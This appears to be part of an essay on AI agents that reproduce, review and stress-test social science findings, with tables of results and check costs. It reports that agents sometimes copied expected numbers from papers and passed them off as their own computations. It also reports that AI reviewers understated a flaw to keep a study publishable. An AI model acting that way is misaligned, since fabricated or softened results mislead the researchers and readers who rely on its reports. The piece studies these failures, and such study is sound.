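Agents can already rerun published analyses on a large scale. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested this with 221 tasks from 54 papers, such as recovering a particular coefficient from the authors' data and code. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and agents were supposed to report this.

The researchers also tested giving the agents the published paper, and then adding an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that matched the paper most closely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

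| Agent and materials | All 221 tasks | The 10 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, data and code only | 93.4% | 100% |
| Claude Code, with the paper | 94.5% | 63.3% |
| Claude Code, with the paper and the instruction | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Codex, data and code only | 62.1% | 100% |
| Codex, with the paper | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Codex, with the paper and the instruction | 74.1% | 60.0% |

With both the paper and the instruction, Codex's overall accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, mostly because it gave up on fewer tasks. But adding the instruction cut the share of impossible tasks it detected from 90% to 60%. When the agents couldn't compute a result, they sometimes copied the expected number from the paper and presented it as their own.

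Access to the paper made Claude Code perform worse even without the instruction. Ten impossible tasks are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the pattern is worrying because a checker should catch papers with missing data. The simplest remedy is to hide the published results from the agent.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues ran a harder test in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, but not the code, the results or the papers themselves. The agents had to write the analysis from scratch and fill in blank copies of the tables. The seven systems got the sign of a coefficient right 78% to 91% of the time, with the best three above 85%. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time.

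Human checkers had already reproduced all 48 papers, so a wrong sign usually reflected a mistake by the agent, missing data or a gap in the description. Gaps and errors in the papers were the largest source of mismatches. In one case, a paper didn't explain which numerical code stood for Democrats, and an agent guessed wrong. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the process, about half of the estimated coefficients differed significantly between runs. A failed reproduction of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a paper's numbers are wrong, though it is a reason to look at the paper more closely.

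The check costs between $0.93 and $7.54 per paper for the systems with known costs. Human checking costs about $365 per study at leading economics journals and $750 at the American Economic Association, according to Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*.

Their experiment compared three ways of dividing the work between researchers and AI. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published result and look for errors. Researchers on AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

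| Team | Reproduced the result | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Humans with AI help | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-led result is out of date because the experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. The difference between the AI-assisted and human-only teams may be more lasting. They reproduced results about equally often, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors. Perhaps they relied on ChatGPT for work that would otherwise have led them to notice problems. Better models might find those errors themselves, but people who trust a better model may also check less.

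A reproduced finding can still be false, since chance results and results calculated from invented data reproduce as easily as any others. Reproduction can catch papers whose numbers don't match their code, a common problem in audited agent-written papers. Authors can run the same check before they submit. The literature improves if they then correct wrong numbers, but a well-documented false positive would pass the check unchanged.

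Agents can also test whether a result survives other defensible analyses. A chance finding is less likely to pass if someone other than the author chooses those analyses. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica describes having Claude Code run this test on one of her own papers. The agent summarised the results by counting how many analyses were significant. She objects that the analyses are not random draws, so the count has no clear meaning. An agent could raise the count by adding near-copies of an analysis that gave a significant result.

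### AI reviewers and human approval

AI reviewers can read every submission but are easy to mislead, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. One reason is that a reviewer shown only the paper depends on text the author controls. In the test of research agents described earlier, an AI auditor did much better when it could also read the code and logs.

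Jessica is more optimistic about the best tools, and expects many of the problems they find to be real. She tells her students to run AI checks on their work before they submit it. She expects acceptance rates to fall at first, then recover as authors build the checks into their work. Some papers will improve as a result, but she warns that science could become a matter of passing checklists.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested what human approval adds. Their system uses a language model to propose and write social science studies. In the restricted version, prepared code handles the data and statistics, and a person must approve the research question, the method for identifying causes and the final paper. In the unrestricted version, the model writes its own analysis code and works without human approval. Expert reviewers found critical failures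 in 72 of 100 unrestricted runs and 16 of 100 restricted runs.

A smaller experiment separated the two safeguards, with 20 runs for each combination.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared code | 4 of 20 failed (20%) | 7 of 20 failed (35%) |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed (45%) | 14 of 20 failed (70%) |

Both safeguards seem to help, but 20 runs are too few to show how much. When the rows are combined, 21 of 40 runs failed without human approval and 13 of 40 failed with it, a difference that chance could explain (p ≈ 0.07).

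Zhu and colleagues also counted failures in a way that favours human approval. They counted a run as a success if the person refused to approve a flawed study, because the system had contained the problem. That makes sense for protecting readers, but someone who rejected every study would bring the failure rate to zero. Judging the approver also requires knowing how many sound studies the person rejected.

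One of their cases shows what a person can add to AI review. The system tried to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. This method requires the two groups to have followed similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test clearly showed that they hadn't. The AI reviewers noticed the problem but at first understated it and tried to keep the study viable by using smaller samples. After several rounds of review, the person in charge refused to approve the paper.

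That person had little to gain from a publishable result. In ordinary research, the person who approves an agent's work is often its author, who may favor publication as strongly as an agent trained on acceptance rates would. Approval by someone else would be a stronger check, but reviewers have limited time, and one with fifty papers to approve in a day may approve them all.

### Experiments designed to break a claim

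Another option is to look for new evidence that would prove the claim wrong. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents make this standard reasonable. An agent that can produce a polished analysis for almost nothing can also run the analyses most likely to overturn its conclusion, so authors have less excuse for omitting them.

To show why a supportive analysis isn't enough, the researchers gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One was to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was to find no relation. Although the researchers had limited both agents to defensible analysis choices, the first reported p = 0.0006 and the second p = 0.855.

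The two estimates conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent found that symptoms fell by 0.0045 points for each unit of vitamin D. The second found almost no change, but its 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060, which is too wide to rule out the first agent's estimate. An agent told to break a claim could therefore succeed by running a weak test, so failing to find an effect should count against a claim only if the test had enough power to detect it.

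Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, an existing system that designs a series of tests a hypothesis could fail. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. If each test is valid given the earlier ones, the e-values can be multiplied. When there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the agent keeps testing until the results look good. But POPPER only analyses existing databases, and more analysis can't correct a flaw in data collection.

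A new experiment can expose bias in the original study. In the memory study imagined in the first section, the training software used many of the test words, so an experiment designed to break the claim would test people on other words.

The main objection is cost. A study needs about 790 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power, so one test costs about $3,900 at an assumed $5 per person. Getting a significant result in the predicted direction would take 1.25 attempts on average (about $4,900) if there is a true effect of that size, and 40 attempts (about $157,000) if there is no effect. The expense discourages false claims, but it also prevents many true ones from being tested, particularly in medicine, where each patient can cost far more than $5.

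Jessica expects that agents may soon run online studies, so that one student could finish a large replication project in a summer instead of a team taking several years. Cheaper studies would allow far more claims to be tested, but would also make it cheaper to keep trying until a false claim passed. At $1 per experiment, the price mentioned for AI participants, 40 attempts would cost $40. A replication would then be convincing only if someone other than the author ran it, or if a public record included every attempt.

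### What each check costs a false claim

The table ranks the checks by how many attempts a false claim needs to pass, relative to a true one. The figures for new and held-out data are calculations that assume 80% power and that the false claim arose by chance. The figures for the next model and AI auditors come from experiments on particular kinds of fault, and the figure for the next model assumes that true effects always pass.

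| Check | Attempts by a false claim per attempt by a true one | How authors could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| New experiment aimed at a likely flaw | 32 | Choose a flaw that the study doesn't have |
| Independent repetition with new data | 32 | Repeat the original bias, or hide failed attempts |
| Held-out data scored once | 32 | Score the data repeatedly |
| Preregistration for the next model | At most 3.7 | File many registrations |
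| AI audit of the paper, code and logs | 3.2 | Run the audit first and alter what it flags |
| AI review of the paper alone | 1.06 | Rewrite the paper |
| Reproduction of the analysis | About 1 | No need, if the code and data are consistent |

Human approval is not ranked because nobody has measured how often approvers reject true and false claims. Nobody has tested the form for experiments on AI agents either.

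New experiments designed to test for a particular flaw rank above simple repetition because they can also expose a bias that repetition and held-out data may share with the original study. They cost too much to require for every paper. Reproduction costs a few dollars and screens out papers whose numbers are wrong, so a journal or funder could use it on every paper and pay for new data only when people intend to act on the finding.
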